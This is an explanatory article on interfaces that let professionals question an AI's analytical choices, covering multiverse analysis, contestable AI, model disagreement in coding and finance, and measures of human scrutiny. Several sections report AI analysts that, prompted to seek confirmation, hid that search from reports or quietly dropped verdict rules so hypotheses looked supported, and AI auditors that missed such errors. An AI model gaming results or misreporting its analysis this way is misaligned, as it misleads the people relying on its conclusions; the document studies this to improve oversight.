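# Interfaces that let professionals question an AI's analytical choices

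## What does it mean to question an AI's analytical choices?

An AI system that analyses data or documents makes many decisions before it gives an answer. It selects evidence, sorts cases into categories, chooses a method, and fills gaps in its instructions with assumptions. A decision is an *analytical choice* if another option would also have been defensible. The answer seldom shows these choices, but an auditor, judge or policy analyst who relies on it also adopts the choices behind it.

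A *multi-perspective audit interface* lets a reviewer examine one AI analysis in more than one way. In *investigative reading*, the reviewer traces the conclusion back to the sources and steps that produced it. In *analytical reading*, the reviewer identifies the choices behind the conclusion and sees how it changes under other choices. In *adversarial reading*, the reviewer looks for the strongest case against the conclusion. The term "multi-perspective audit interface" is descriptive and doesn't name an established product category. Few systems support all three readings, and most of the research concerns interfaces that support one of them.

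Ordinary chat windows make it hard to question an AI's analytical choices. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman discuss Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge who considered whether an insurance clause about "landscaping" covered an in-ground trampoline. Dictionaries did not settle the question, so he asked large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, almost certainly through ordinary chat interfaces. Nielsen and colleagues object that such an interface delivers one final answer from one model, hides the noisy process that produced it, and gives the user no easy way to compare several outputs. They want interfaces that help users notice and recover from both factual mistakes and choices that do not suit the context. Unsuitable choices are probably harder to notice, because an answer can contain one even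 when every statement in it is true.

### Conclusions, explanations and choices

An explanation can accurately describe why an AI system reached a conclusion without covering the choices made in building the system. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, in *Shaping Our Tools*, use the example of a model that sorts patients into low, medium and high risk of breast cancer. "High risk" is the conclusion. If the model uses 500 features, a useful explanation identifies the few that mattered most for a particular patient. A doctor could understand that explanation completely and still not know which patients' records went into the training data, how the developers cleaned them, or why the line between medium and high risk falls where it does.

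Disciplines differ in how much disclosure they expect. Computer scientists, as Kluttz and colleagues describe them, usually take transparency to mean openness about a model's internals or its outputs, and pay less attention to the subjective choices that went into the design. Statisticians and social scientists also expect researchers to disclose how they gathered and cleaned the data, which methods they used and which thresholds they set. A reviewer of analytical choices needs this wider disclosure. A contrastive explanation ("why high risk instead of medium?") partly meets this need by introducing an alternative, but the alternative is only another output of the same model, and the developers' decisions stay fixed.

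A language model's hidden choices may include which question it answers. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks whether we should fear death and is told that the fear is natural but not useful. The reply answers an easier question, whether the fear is useful, and nothing on the screen shows that the question has changed. If the user then asks for reasons, the model could well argue fluently about usefulness without ever addressing the change. Ye and colleagues hold that users need to understand an answer's assumptions and the alternatives to it before they can evaluate it.

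### An invented example: one payroll, two pay gaps

The following company is invented. It has two departments and 200 employees.

| Department | Men | Women | Salary of each employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 60,000 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 40,000 |

An executive asks an AI system for the company's gender pay gap, and the system reports a single figure. Suppose the company has two departments. One employs 80 men and 20 women and pays everyone 60,000, and the other employs 20 men and 80 women and pays everyone 40,000. Across the whole company, men average 56,000 and women average 44,000, a gap of 12,000, or 21.4% of the men's average. If the system instead compares men and women within each department, the gap is zero.

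An analyst can defend either adjusting for department or not adjusting, and the arithmetic is sound both ways. An analyst who adjusts compares people in the same part of the company and finds no difference in pay. An analyst who does not adjust measures how much less the average woman earns than the average man, and might add that if the company steers women into department B, adjusting for department removes the inequality at issue.

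*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *task-valid* results, which satisfy the request as written, from *user-valid* results, which also fit the purpose and circumstances of the person who made the request. In one example, a teacher asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The teacher reviews the agent's actions, checks that the price matches the website, and has the agent buy the tickets. When the class arrives, it owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

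Both pay-gap figures are task-valid, but which one is user-valid depends on what the executive wants to know. The 0% figure is relevant to a dispute over whether men and women in the same department receive equal pay, while the 21.4% figure is relevant to a review of who holds the well-paid jobs. An executive who sees "0%" and infers that women do as well as men in this company has misread a correct result, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. A more capable model would not necessarily help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that even an agent that always found a task-valid result might not meet its user's needs, because nobody can anticipate every choice when writing a request.

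### Reading the pay report in three ways

For investigative reading, the screen has to show sources and steps: the payroll file, the rows the system used, any rows it dropped, the formula, and a link from each of these to the figure in the report. A reviewer who doubts the 21.4% figure can then check that the file holds 200 people with the right salaries. If the file wrongly listed the 20 women in department A at 40,000, the gap would come out at 28.6%, and comparing the file with the original payroll would expose the mistake.

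Tracing works less well on omissions. An AI system's *trace* is the record of steps, actions and stated reasons that it shows its user. For the 21.4% figure, the trace might have lines for loading the file, averaging by sex and dividing, but it might well have none for leaving out department, because an omission need not be a step. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues object that an interface offering only the trace therefore relies on users to notice decisions they did not think to specify. That is a lot to expect. When they asked the 48 novice data analysts in their study what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative variable or statistical model. The participants knew some statistics but lacked the expertise to map out the alternatives, so experienced analysts may well do better.

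Analytical reading needs a different display that lists the choices, the options for each, and the result of each combination. In the pay example, a second choice is which kind of average to use. The median man earns 60,000 and the median woman 40,000, a gap of 33.3%. With two options for each of the two choices, the display has four cells.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 21.4% | 33.3% |
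| Within each department | 0% | 0% |

A reviewer can see from the table that whether there is a gap at all depends on how the analysis treats department. The kind of average affects only the size of the gap, and only in the top row, so the treatment of department is the choice to argue about. Which cell belongs in the report depends on the report's purpose, which the reviewer has to supply because it isn't in the table.

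To support adversarial reading, an interface must show objections to the AI's analysis, with the counter-evidence for each and enough sourcing for the reviewer to check it. If the AI reports a pay gap of zero, an opponent would argue that the inequality comes from who works in which department, and would look for records of who applied to department A, whom managers placed there, and how often women moved up from B. If the AI reports a gap of 21.4%, the opponent would argue that the figure mixes different jobs, and would cite the identical salaries within each department.

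The two kinds of display overlap here, since both bring up the department. But an analytical display reworks the data at hand, while an opponent can introduce evidence that isn't in the payroll, such as the placement records. An opponent also argues for one side, so the reviewer still has to judge whether that side is right.

### Older practices of challenge

Courts have long tested testimony in a comparable way. In cross-examination, a lawyer asks the other side's witnesses how they know what they claim and puts the contrary account to them. *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security* traces devil's advocacy to the Vatican, which in 1587 created the office of *advocatus diaboli* to argue against making a candidate a saint.

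Intelligence agencies now count devil's advocacy among their structured analytic techniques, which are methods for organising an analyst's thinking. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents such techniques as a way to deal with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, describe three families. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments explicit, contrarian techniques challenge current thinking, and imaginative techniques encourage new perspectives and scenarios. US agencies used these methods more after their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, but Artner and colleagues found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the methods improve analysis.

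In multiverse analysis, a method from statistics, analysts run every defensible combination of analytical choices and report how the result varies. The four-cell pay table is a very small example.

### Contestable AI

The closest work in AI research is on contestable AI. The field is small, and the position paper *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) says that state-of-the-art approaches mostly neglect the need for contestability. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) define contestable systems as open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lifecycle, during design and development as well as after a decision. From a literature review, they collect measures that would serve each of the three readings, although they do not group them that way. Operators can log the state of the model, the inputs and the decision rules behind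 each outcome. Users can work in a "sandbox", changing the inputs to see how the outputs change. A second automated system, outside the organisation that runs the first, can check the first system's decisions, and cases where the two disagree can go to a human.

Alfrink and colleagues also distinguish an explanation of how a system reached a decision from a justification of why the decision is good, and they hold that people who contest a decision need both. In the pay example, the formula is the explanation, and a reason for leaving department out would be the justification.

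Tad Hirsch and colleagues made contestability a design objective in 2017, after their work on a machine-learning system for psychotherapy. They wanted users to be able to follow the reasoning behind each prediction, ask questions and record disagreement. Kluttz and colleagues extend the idea to professionals in general. They argue that an approach based on explanations leaves challenges to be made outside the system, through appeals and exception handling, whereas a contestable system lets experts question and reshape its reasoning as they work. They describe contestable design as "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques".

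Others define contestability more narrowly. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses the submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, most of which treated contestation as a process after the fact, such as an appeal, rather than something designers can build into a system. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) limits the term to information that a person can use as grounds for demanding the reversal of a decision. That person is a layperson who has received an unfavourable decision, whereas a professional reviewer can question an analysis before anyone acts on it.

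*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) is also about the affected individual, but it defines the grounds for a challenge precisely enough to be useful here. For a lender, let y be 1 if an applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. The *normatively correct* decision is to lend if y = 1. The lender cannot observe y in advance and has to rely on the applicant's features x, such as salary. Let p(x) be the true probability of repayment given those features, and let τ be a threshold that reflects how much risk the lender accepts. The *epistemically correct* decision is to lend if p(x) > τ. In practice the lender has only an estimated model, p̂, and the features on file, x̃, and lends if p̂(x̃) > τ. An applicant has grounds to contest the actual decision when it differs from either of the correct ones. The applicant does not dispute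 the threshold itself, because the challenge holds lenders to their own principles.

Three kinds of evidence can support such a challenge: wrong information about the applicant, equally well-supported models that give conflicting results for the applicant, and neglected facts that would overturn the decision. These closely match what investigative, analytical and adversarial reading would uncover, although Freiesleben and colleagues do not make the comparison. In their analysis, standard explanations give weaker grounds for a challenge. If an explanation implies that asking for a larger loan would have raised the chance of approval, the applicant may suspect that the model makes errors in cases similar to hers, but this does not establish that the decision about her was wrong.

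The scheme assumes that a fact, repayment, makes a decision right or wrong. No such fact settles whether to adjust for department. Nothing in the payroll could show that either choice was a mistake, so a reviewer who questions it can demand a reason and the figure that the other choice would produce, but hardly a correction.

When a user corrects an AI's reasoning, it matters whether the correction carries over to later cases. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents ArgEval, a system that derives its predictions from an explicit structure of arguments. A user can correct the reasoning in a single case, and because the system reuses general patterns of reasoning, the correction can also change its predictions in later cases. The paper calls this property *global contestability*. In a pay analysis built on the same principle, a reviewer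 who objected to the missing department figure one year would not have to object again the next.

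## How much do AI conclusions depend on choices the reader does not see?

The pay report depended on two choices, so a table of four cells could show all its possible results. Most analyses involve far more choices, but their reports usually give one result. Statisticians call the many routes from one dataset to different possible results the *garden of forking paths*, a phrase that Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken applied to the problem in 2013. Their argument concerns the p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) summarises their argument that an analyst who runs only one test can still report an invalid p-value if the data influenced the choice of test, because the same analyst might have run a different test on different data.

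### From one analysis to a multiverse

Multiverse analysis runs the alternative analyses that a researcher could reasonably have chosen. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out that raw data do not yield a single dataset for analysis. Someone has to exclude some records, transform others and sort them into categories, and each reasonable combination of these decisions produces another dataset and perhaps another result. They re-examined a published finding about women's fertility, relationship status and religiosity. The original test gave p = .012, below the conventional threshold of .05, according to Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2019) in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis (and a Few Other Things)*. Steegen and colleagues used the example to show that relying on one version of the data, as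 that test did, can mislead.

In this procedure, the analyst lists the decision points and the defensible options at each, runs every combination, and reports how the results vary. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a new discharge policy reduced readmissions.

| Decision | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a readmission | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
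| Which cases to exclude | None | Planned returns | Planned returns and transfers |
| Missing records | Drop the patient | Fill in the average | Estimate from other fields |
| What to adjust for | Age | Age and diagnosis | Age, diagnosis and income |
| What to compare with | Previous year | Previous three years | Same months last year |

Five decisions with three options each allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 different analyses. A sixth such decision would raise the number to 729, and ten would give 59,049. An AI system that reports one figure for this hospital shows the reader only one of the 243 analyses.

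Listing the options takes more judgement than running them. Short (2026) observes in *Multicurious* that analytical choices are often defensible without much theory behind them. It is therefore seldom obvious where the list should end. Including a weak option widens the spread of results for no good reason, while leaving out a defensible one makes the result look firmer than it is. Balaji and colleagues cite critics who complain that most multiverse analyses offer no justification for the alternatives they include.

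An analyst who chooses alternative analyses after seeing the results can pick those that favour the conclusion they want. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents reanalyse 324 finance papers. As a safeguard, one agent fixes the full grid of alternatives and the method of statistical inference before any agent estimates an alternative, and no agent may read outside critiques or replications of the paper being reanalysed.

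Gao and Xiao (2026) define three measures in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. The *sign-consistency rate* is the share of valid analyses whose effect points in the published direction. The *survival rate* is the share that also reach p < .05. The *invalidation rate* of a choice is the difference between the highest and lowest survival rates among its options. In one paper they examined, the conclusion survived in 58% of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another definition. The invalidation rate for the choice of definition is therefore 56 percentage points, and anyone who accepts the conclusion has to accept the published definition too.

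### Twenty-nine teams and one question about football

Before AI agents could do this work, researchers recruited people to test how much results depend on analytical choices. Much of the later work is modeled on *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), in which Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams (61 analysts in total) the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates, reported as odds ratios where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not.

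A reader who saw only one of these reports could have reached either answer. Checking the quality of the analyses would not have resolved the disagreement, because peer ratings did not explain the variation in results.

Even a long list of known choices may explain little of why results differ. In a later exercise, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The features of the analyses that the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variance in results. According to Balaji and colleagues, 95.2% remained unexplained. An accurate display of the main choices in such an analysis could still miss most of what affected the result.

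### AI analysts in place of the teams

Balaji and colleagues tried their system on analyses from an earlier experiment that replaced the human teams with autonomous AI analysts. The experiment used three datasets: the football data, a randomised trial of AI tools for software developers, and a US election survey. Each AI analyst received a dataset and a hypothesis, wrote and ran its own code, and reported the hypothesis as supported or not supported.

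The experimenters varied the language model and also the *persona*, the outlook that the prompt gave the analyst. They wrote five:

- The standard persona was an expert statistician committed to rigour and transparency.
- The negative persona suspected that the hypothesis was false.
- The positive persona was convinced that it was true, but still had to follow sound practice.
- The confirmation-seeking persona had to search many specifications for the strongest defensible evidence in favour.
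- The strong confirmation-seeking persona had the same task in more forceful terms, with an order not to mention it in the report.

A separate AI auditor then read each report alongside the full record of the work. It scored the analysis from 0 to 10 on twelve dimensions, such as whether the method suited the data and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate, and judged whether the run was compliant. The experimenters compared the results of all runs with those of the compliant runs alone.

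Effect sizes, p-values and conclusions varied widely on all three datasets, and the experimenters traced the variation to choices in data preparation, model specification and statistical inference. The negative and positive personas changed the results only slightly. The two confirmation-seeking personas changed them much more on the football and developer data, though less on the election survey. When the experimenters dropped the runs that failed the audit, the gap between personas narrowed but did not close, so the personas had also influenced analyses that the auditor considered sound.

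In one case, the decisions that a human team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion. The experimenters gave AI analysts the team's written specification from the football exercise and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The new estimates clustered around the team's original figure.

### One model's habits can look like consensus

Gao and Xiao had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about a US exchange-traded fund, using ten years of trading data. The agents ran on two of Anthropic's Claude models. One hypothesis concerned how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance between agents. For other hypotheses, no single choice explained as much of the variance, and for one of them the most influential choice explained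 only 14%.

Agents running on the same model tended to measure market efficiency the same way. On the Sonnet model, 87% of agents used autocorrelation measures, while every agent on the Opus model used variance ratios. Both families of measures are accepted in finance. Someone who ran only Opus, even many times, would have seen variance ratios every time and had no hint that there was an alternative.

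The same thing happened with OpenAI's Codex models. Of 35 agents, 34 measured volume in shares, and the middle half of their estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points a year, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. The narrower spread reflects a shared preference for one measure and is not evidence that the measure is right. None of the 150 Claude agents used a way of estimating change that 58% of human teams had used in a comparable study, although Gao and Xiao concede that their instructions may have favoured the method the agents chose.

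After written AI peer review, 42% of agents changed their measure, but the overall spread hardly moved. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80 to 99% within some families of measures. Gao and Xiao attribute this drop to imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, so it is hard to see the switches as agents working out which measure is better.

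### The prompt as a hidden choice

Studies differ on how much an AI analyst's assigned beliefs affect its findings. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each 20 times. When the prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration outlook, their methods changed, but their overall estimates and verdicts did not.

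A different experiment on immigration data found a large effect when agents were given pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas. The agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates reported by human teams of opposing ideologies. The two studies used different prompts and agents, so their results do not directly refute each other. Neither supports a general rule that stating a belief in the prompt is harmless.

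Alizadeh and colleagues did find a strong effect when they gave the agents a blunter instruction, to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates stayed essentially the same, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. An analyst needs a rule for turning many estimates into one verdict, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant. Under the new instruction, Claude Code tended to leave this rule out. A multiverse display of the estimates would have looked normal because the change came in the last step, when Claude Code drew the conclusion that a busy reader is most likely to remember.

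### Choices that never reach the text

Balaji and colleagues use the term *silent decision* for a choice that appears in an analysis's code but not in its written report. Their system, ForkSCOPE, extracts each decision from the code, links it to any sentence in the report that describes it, and groups the alternatives that different analyses used at the same point. Decisions with no matching sentence are silent. ForkSCOPE builds its list of choices from the analyses because a list fixed in advance can miss some. In the experiment with five personas, about a third of the 1,120 decisions the experimenters recovered fell outside their prepared categories.

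Human researchers also leave choices out of their reports. Gao and Xiao had AI agents run a multiverse analysis on each of ten published studies from a leading management journal. The agents reproduced every original estimate. Under other valid choices, the direction of the effect mostly held, but statistical significance often did not. In one study, all 216 analyses found an effect in the published direction, and 30% met the full test, which also required statistical significance. In another, 77% found an effect in the published direction, and none met the full test. The papers mostly did not discuss the choices most likely to overturn their conclusions, and five of the ten explicitly claimed a robustness that did not hold on the study's own data.

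Gao and Xiao picked five of the ten studies at random and chose the others for convenience or subject, so these proportions can't be generalized to all published research. The method costs a median of $56 per study, which is cheap enough to repeat.

### When the AI invents the categories

Much professional analysis starts with text, such as interviews, complaints or case notes. The analyst draws up a *codebook*, a list of categories with rules for applying them, and then assigns passages to the categories. A summary of "the main themes" depends on both steps, but the reader usually sees only the themes.

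Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, audited both steps. They used 668 interviews from one organisation on six topics, including employee engagement and the use of AI at work, and divided them into 13,166 passages. For each topic, eight models from five companies read the same 15 interviews and each wrote a codebook, 48 in total. Each model then coded all the passages three times with its own codebooks and three times with a shared set written by one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

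The codebooks differed considerably. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 categories per topic and DeepSeek's model averaged 25. On workload, Opus had separate categories for overall sustainability, working hours, the causes of workload, protected time and recovery, and stress or energy. GPT-4.1 had three: intensity and sustainability, prioritisation and allocation, and fragmentation and task switching. A manager who reads a summary built on GPT-4.1's codebook gets no separate count for recovery time and can't tell from its absence whether employees raised it.

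To measure agreement in applying the categories, Tamme and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Since a passage can have several codes, the measure counts two partly overlapping sets of codes as partial agreement.

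When a model repeated its own work with its own codebook, average alpha ranged from .76 to .92, depending on the model. When different models applied the shared codebook, the average was about .69. This means their disagreement was about 31% of what chance would produce, not that they agreed on 69% of passages. For the most consistent model repeating its own work, disagreement was about 8% of what chance would produce.

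Consistency between runs of one model is weak evidence that another model would have interpreted the interviews in the same way. Someone who has only one model's themes may be tempted to rely on the high figure, because rerunning the analysis is easy and the output will look much the same. Even the figure of .69 leaves out part of the difference between models, because they had to use the same categories. In practice, a second model would probably start by writing different categories.

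Several features of the audit make these numbers harder to interpret. It counts two models as agreeing when both leave a passage uncoded, and models using their own codebooks left roughly a quarter to two-fifths of passages uncoded. Each model wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of the difference between codebooks could be chance variation that would also appear between two codebooks from the same model. Tamme and colleagues had no human reference coding, and they do not claim to know which codebook was best.

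### Disagreement or error?

Results can differ because the question is ambiguous, because several methods are reasonable, or because somebody made a mistake. Readers can't tell from a wide spread alone whether a mistake contributed to it.

Gao and Xiao's trading data suggest that agents disagreed about volume because they chose different measures, rather than because they executed the analysis carelessly. Among agents that chose the same measure, the middle half of estimates spanned at most 0.25 percentage points a year, compared with 10.7 among all agents. Careless execution should have produced disagreement within each measure too. Dollar volume and share volume are different quantities, and both calculations can be right. On another hypothesis, agents that made the same main choice still differed by several points, so the cause of that disagreement is less clear.

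In their study of published papers, Gao and Xiao tried to sort good options from bad before anyone saw a result. One agent proposed options and a second rated them against a fixed rubric. Of 1,857 options, the second agent rated 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624 questionable. The third rated questionable suggests that the line between disagreement and error is itself open to dispute. In three papers, the agent rated the authors' own headline choice invalid. Gao and Xiao warn against reading their findings as automated verdicts, and a human specialist would have to decide whether the authors or the agent had erred in these cases.

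Plain mistakes are easier to identify. Agents that reviewed the code for the same study found that one agent had called an invalid procedure a randomisation test. Another had built a placebo test, which should find no effect, in a way that let the real effect leak into it. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers. But the auditor in the experiment with five personas did not consistently catch a simple mistake. In under 1% of analyses, the AI analyst confused the direction of the effect and so gave the wrong verdict. The experimenters corrected these cases with a mechanical rule.

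Passing review is some evidence that an analysis is defensible, but reviewers can pass reports that contradict each other. In the immigration experiment that reproduced the ideological gap, 86% of the AI reports passed an independent AI review and 78% satisfied a majority of human experts. The experimenters concluded that the problem was often selective reporting from many defensible analyses. They proposed the *m-value*, the probability that a plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one, so a low m-value marks a result as unusual. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) objects that the m-value depends on which analyses count as plausible, and that an unusual result may or may not have good statistical evidence behind it.

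Errors in coded text can be measured only where there is an accepted answer. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, measured the accuracy of AI coders on four existing datasets with accepted answers. Accuracy was higher where the coders had argued intensely and failed to agree, so disagreement between coders is a poor sign of error. Tamme and colleagues' interviews had no accepted answers, so their audit can't show whether a model that disagreed with the rest had misread a passage or noticed something the others missed.

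Some conclusions fail the more basic test of whether the data contain a signal at all. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues alter the data in reasonable ways and check whether an AI agent can still distinguish signal from noise. They applied the checks to OpenAI's Codex on 11 real datasets. In six of them, a positive conclusion was not well supported, even though the agent might have reported one in a single run. The agents' stated confidence was also a poor guide to how stable their conclusions were.

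## How is scrutiny measured, and why do explanations alone often fail to improve it?

Human reviewers are largely responsible for checking an AI agent's conclusions. To test whether an interface helps them, experimenters give people AI output containing known mistakes and compare their judgments with and without the interface. Mistakes that the experimenters plant are called *seeded errors*.

### Measures of scrutiny

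The *detection rate* is the share of wrong findings that a reviewer rejects. The *false-rejection rate* is the share of correct findings that the reviewer rejects. *Final accuracy* is the share of the reviewer's decisions that are right. Many experimenters also record time and confidence, but neither measures quality, because a slow reviewer may be careful or confused and a confident one may be wrong.

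When the AI's output is a number, experimenters can measure how far it moves people:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (shown − initial)

Weight of advice measures how far a reviewer moves from an initial estimate toward the AI's figure, where 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. If a reviewer first estimates 2, then sees the AI's figure of 10 and settles on 8, the weight of advice is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. That influence can be good or bad. This shift would reduce the reviewer's error from 7 to 1 if the true figure were 9, but increase it from 1 to 5 if the true figure were 3.

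Detection, false rejection and accuracy can be measured only where there is a right answer, and a choice such as whether to adjust for department does not have one. Studies of such choices therefore need other measures, such as whether reviewers notice a choice or can name an alternative to it.

### Why more rejection is not better scrutiny

Suppose an AI system produces 100 findings, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A is suspicious and rejects 35 findings. Reviewer B rejects only 12. Reviewer C accepts all 100 without reading them.

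| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong findings rejected (of 20) | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Right findings rejected (of 80) | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 75 | 88 | 80 |

Reviewer A catches the most errors but has the lowest accuracy of the three. A would rank first in a study that reported only detection, but below the person who read nothing in a study that reported only accuracy. Describing what a reviewer is doing therefore requires both how often they reject incorrect output and how often they reject correct output.

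Which reviewer an organisation should prefer depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a missed error does k times as much harm as a false rejection. Reviewer A misses 5 errors and wrongly rejects 20 findings, for a total harm of 5k + 20. Reviewer B misses 10 errors and wrongly rejects 2 findings, for a total of 10k + 2. A is the better reviewer if 5k + 20 < 10k + 2, or k > 3.6. In a hospital, a missed error could easily do that much more harm than a repeated check.

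The number of false alarms per error caught also depends on how common errors are. If only one finding in 100 were wrong and A's rates stayed the same, A would reject about 33 correct findings for every error caught. Experimenters tend to include many errors because they need enough to measure detection, so a tool that does well in an experiment could produce mostly false alarms at work.

Researchers often describe the goal as *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this *outcome-graded* reliance and object that nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. A lender might receive two identical loan applications with identical AI advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the advice was appropriate in only one case, although the lender could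 not have told the two applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer a *strategy-graded* definition, under which people should accept advice when the AI is more likely to be right than they are. But a reviewer who applies this definition using only the AI's track record will never catch an individual mistake, because the track record is the same for every finding.

Perfect reliance doesn't guarantee good results either. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels 10% of images correctly and two people who can always tell which labels are correct. Both accept those labels and do the rest themselves. Working alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, so their final accuracies are 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5).

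### What the pooled experiments found

Designers have often tried to improve reliance by adding an explanation to the AI's advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result.

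When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one of the pooled studies, which used the same design for several tasks, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and the two together reached 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer's own expertise may improve scrutiny more than an explanation does.

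Explanations could affect accuracy even when their average effect is near zero. They could raise it when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong, and the two effects could cancel out. The pooled results also varied widely between experiments.

Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of language models. The same three researchers have since built an automated review of 420 papers on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

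That gain isn't yet evidence of better scrutiny. Explanations could produce it merely by encouraging people to defer to the AI, because deferring to a more accurate AI also improves on working alone. The comparison is also exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage.

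### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI claims that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the person can only solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

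The same form of explanation can succeed on one task and fail on another. An AI can support the answer that Einstein was born in Ulm by highlighting the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, and the reader needs nothing else. Highlighting works badly for judging whether a film review is favourable. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI wrongly labels a review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who checks only the highlighted words will find support for the wrong answer.

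Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the pair did outperform the better of the two. In the other three, the pair did so without a verifiable explanation, but so did people who saw only the AI's advice and confidence. The pattern fits the theory closely, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were public, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

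Most of the explanations in the list show which features influenced the AI. A loan officer may learn that income counted heavily against an applicant and still have no way to check whether the applicant will repay. Even an accurate account of how the AI reached its answer can still leave the answer uncheckable. (A later section discusses whether such accounts are accurate.) Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions on individual cases and allow that explanations may be more useful for debugging or auditing a model as a whole.

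### The white-box paradox

An explanation can also make scrutiny worse. Explanations are supposed to open up a black box, meaning a system whose workings nobody can see. Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI?* describes a *white-box paradox*, in which people trust a system too much because its logic seems intelligible, whether or not its advice is correct. A persuasive explanation can then keep them from noticing an error it should have exposed.

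*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) also describes users who reject correct advice because its explanation is inadequate. Fregosi reports that in her group's research, misleading explanations led to worse decisions even when the AI's recommendation was accurate. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of medical imaging, found that explanations improved performance when their correctness matched that of the advice and harmed it when it did not, for example when a correct diagnosis came with an explanation full of inaccuracies.

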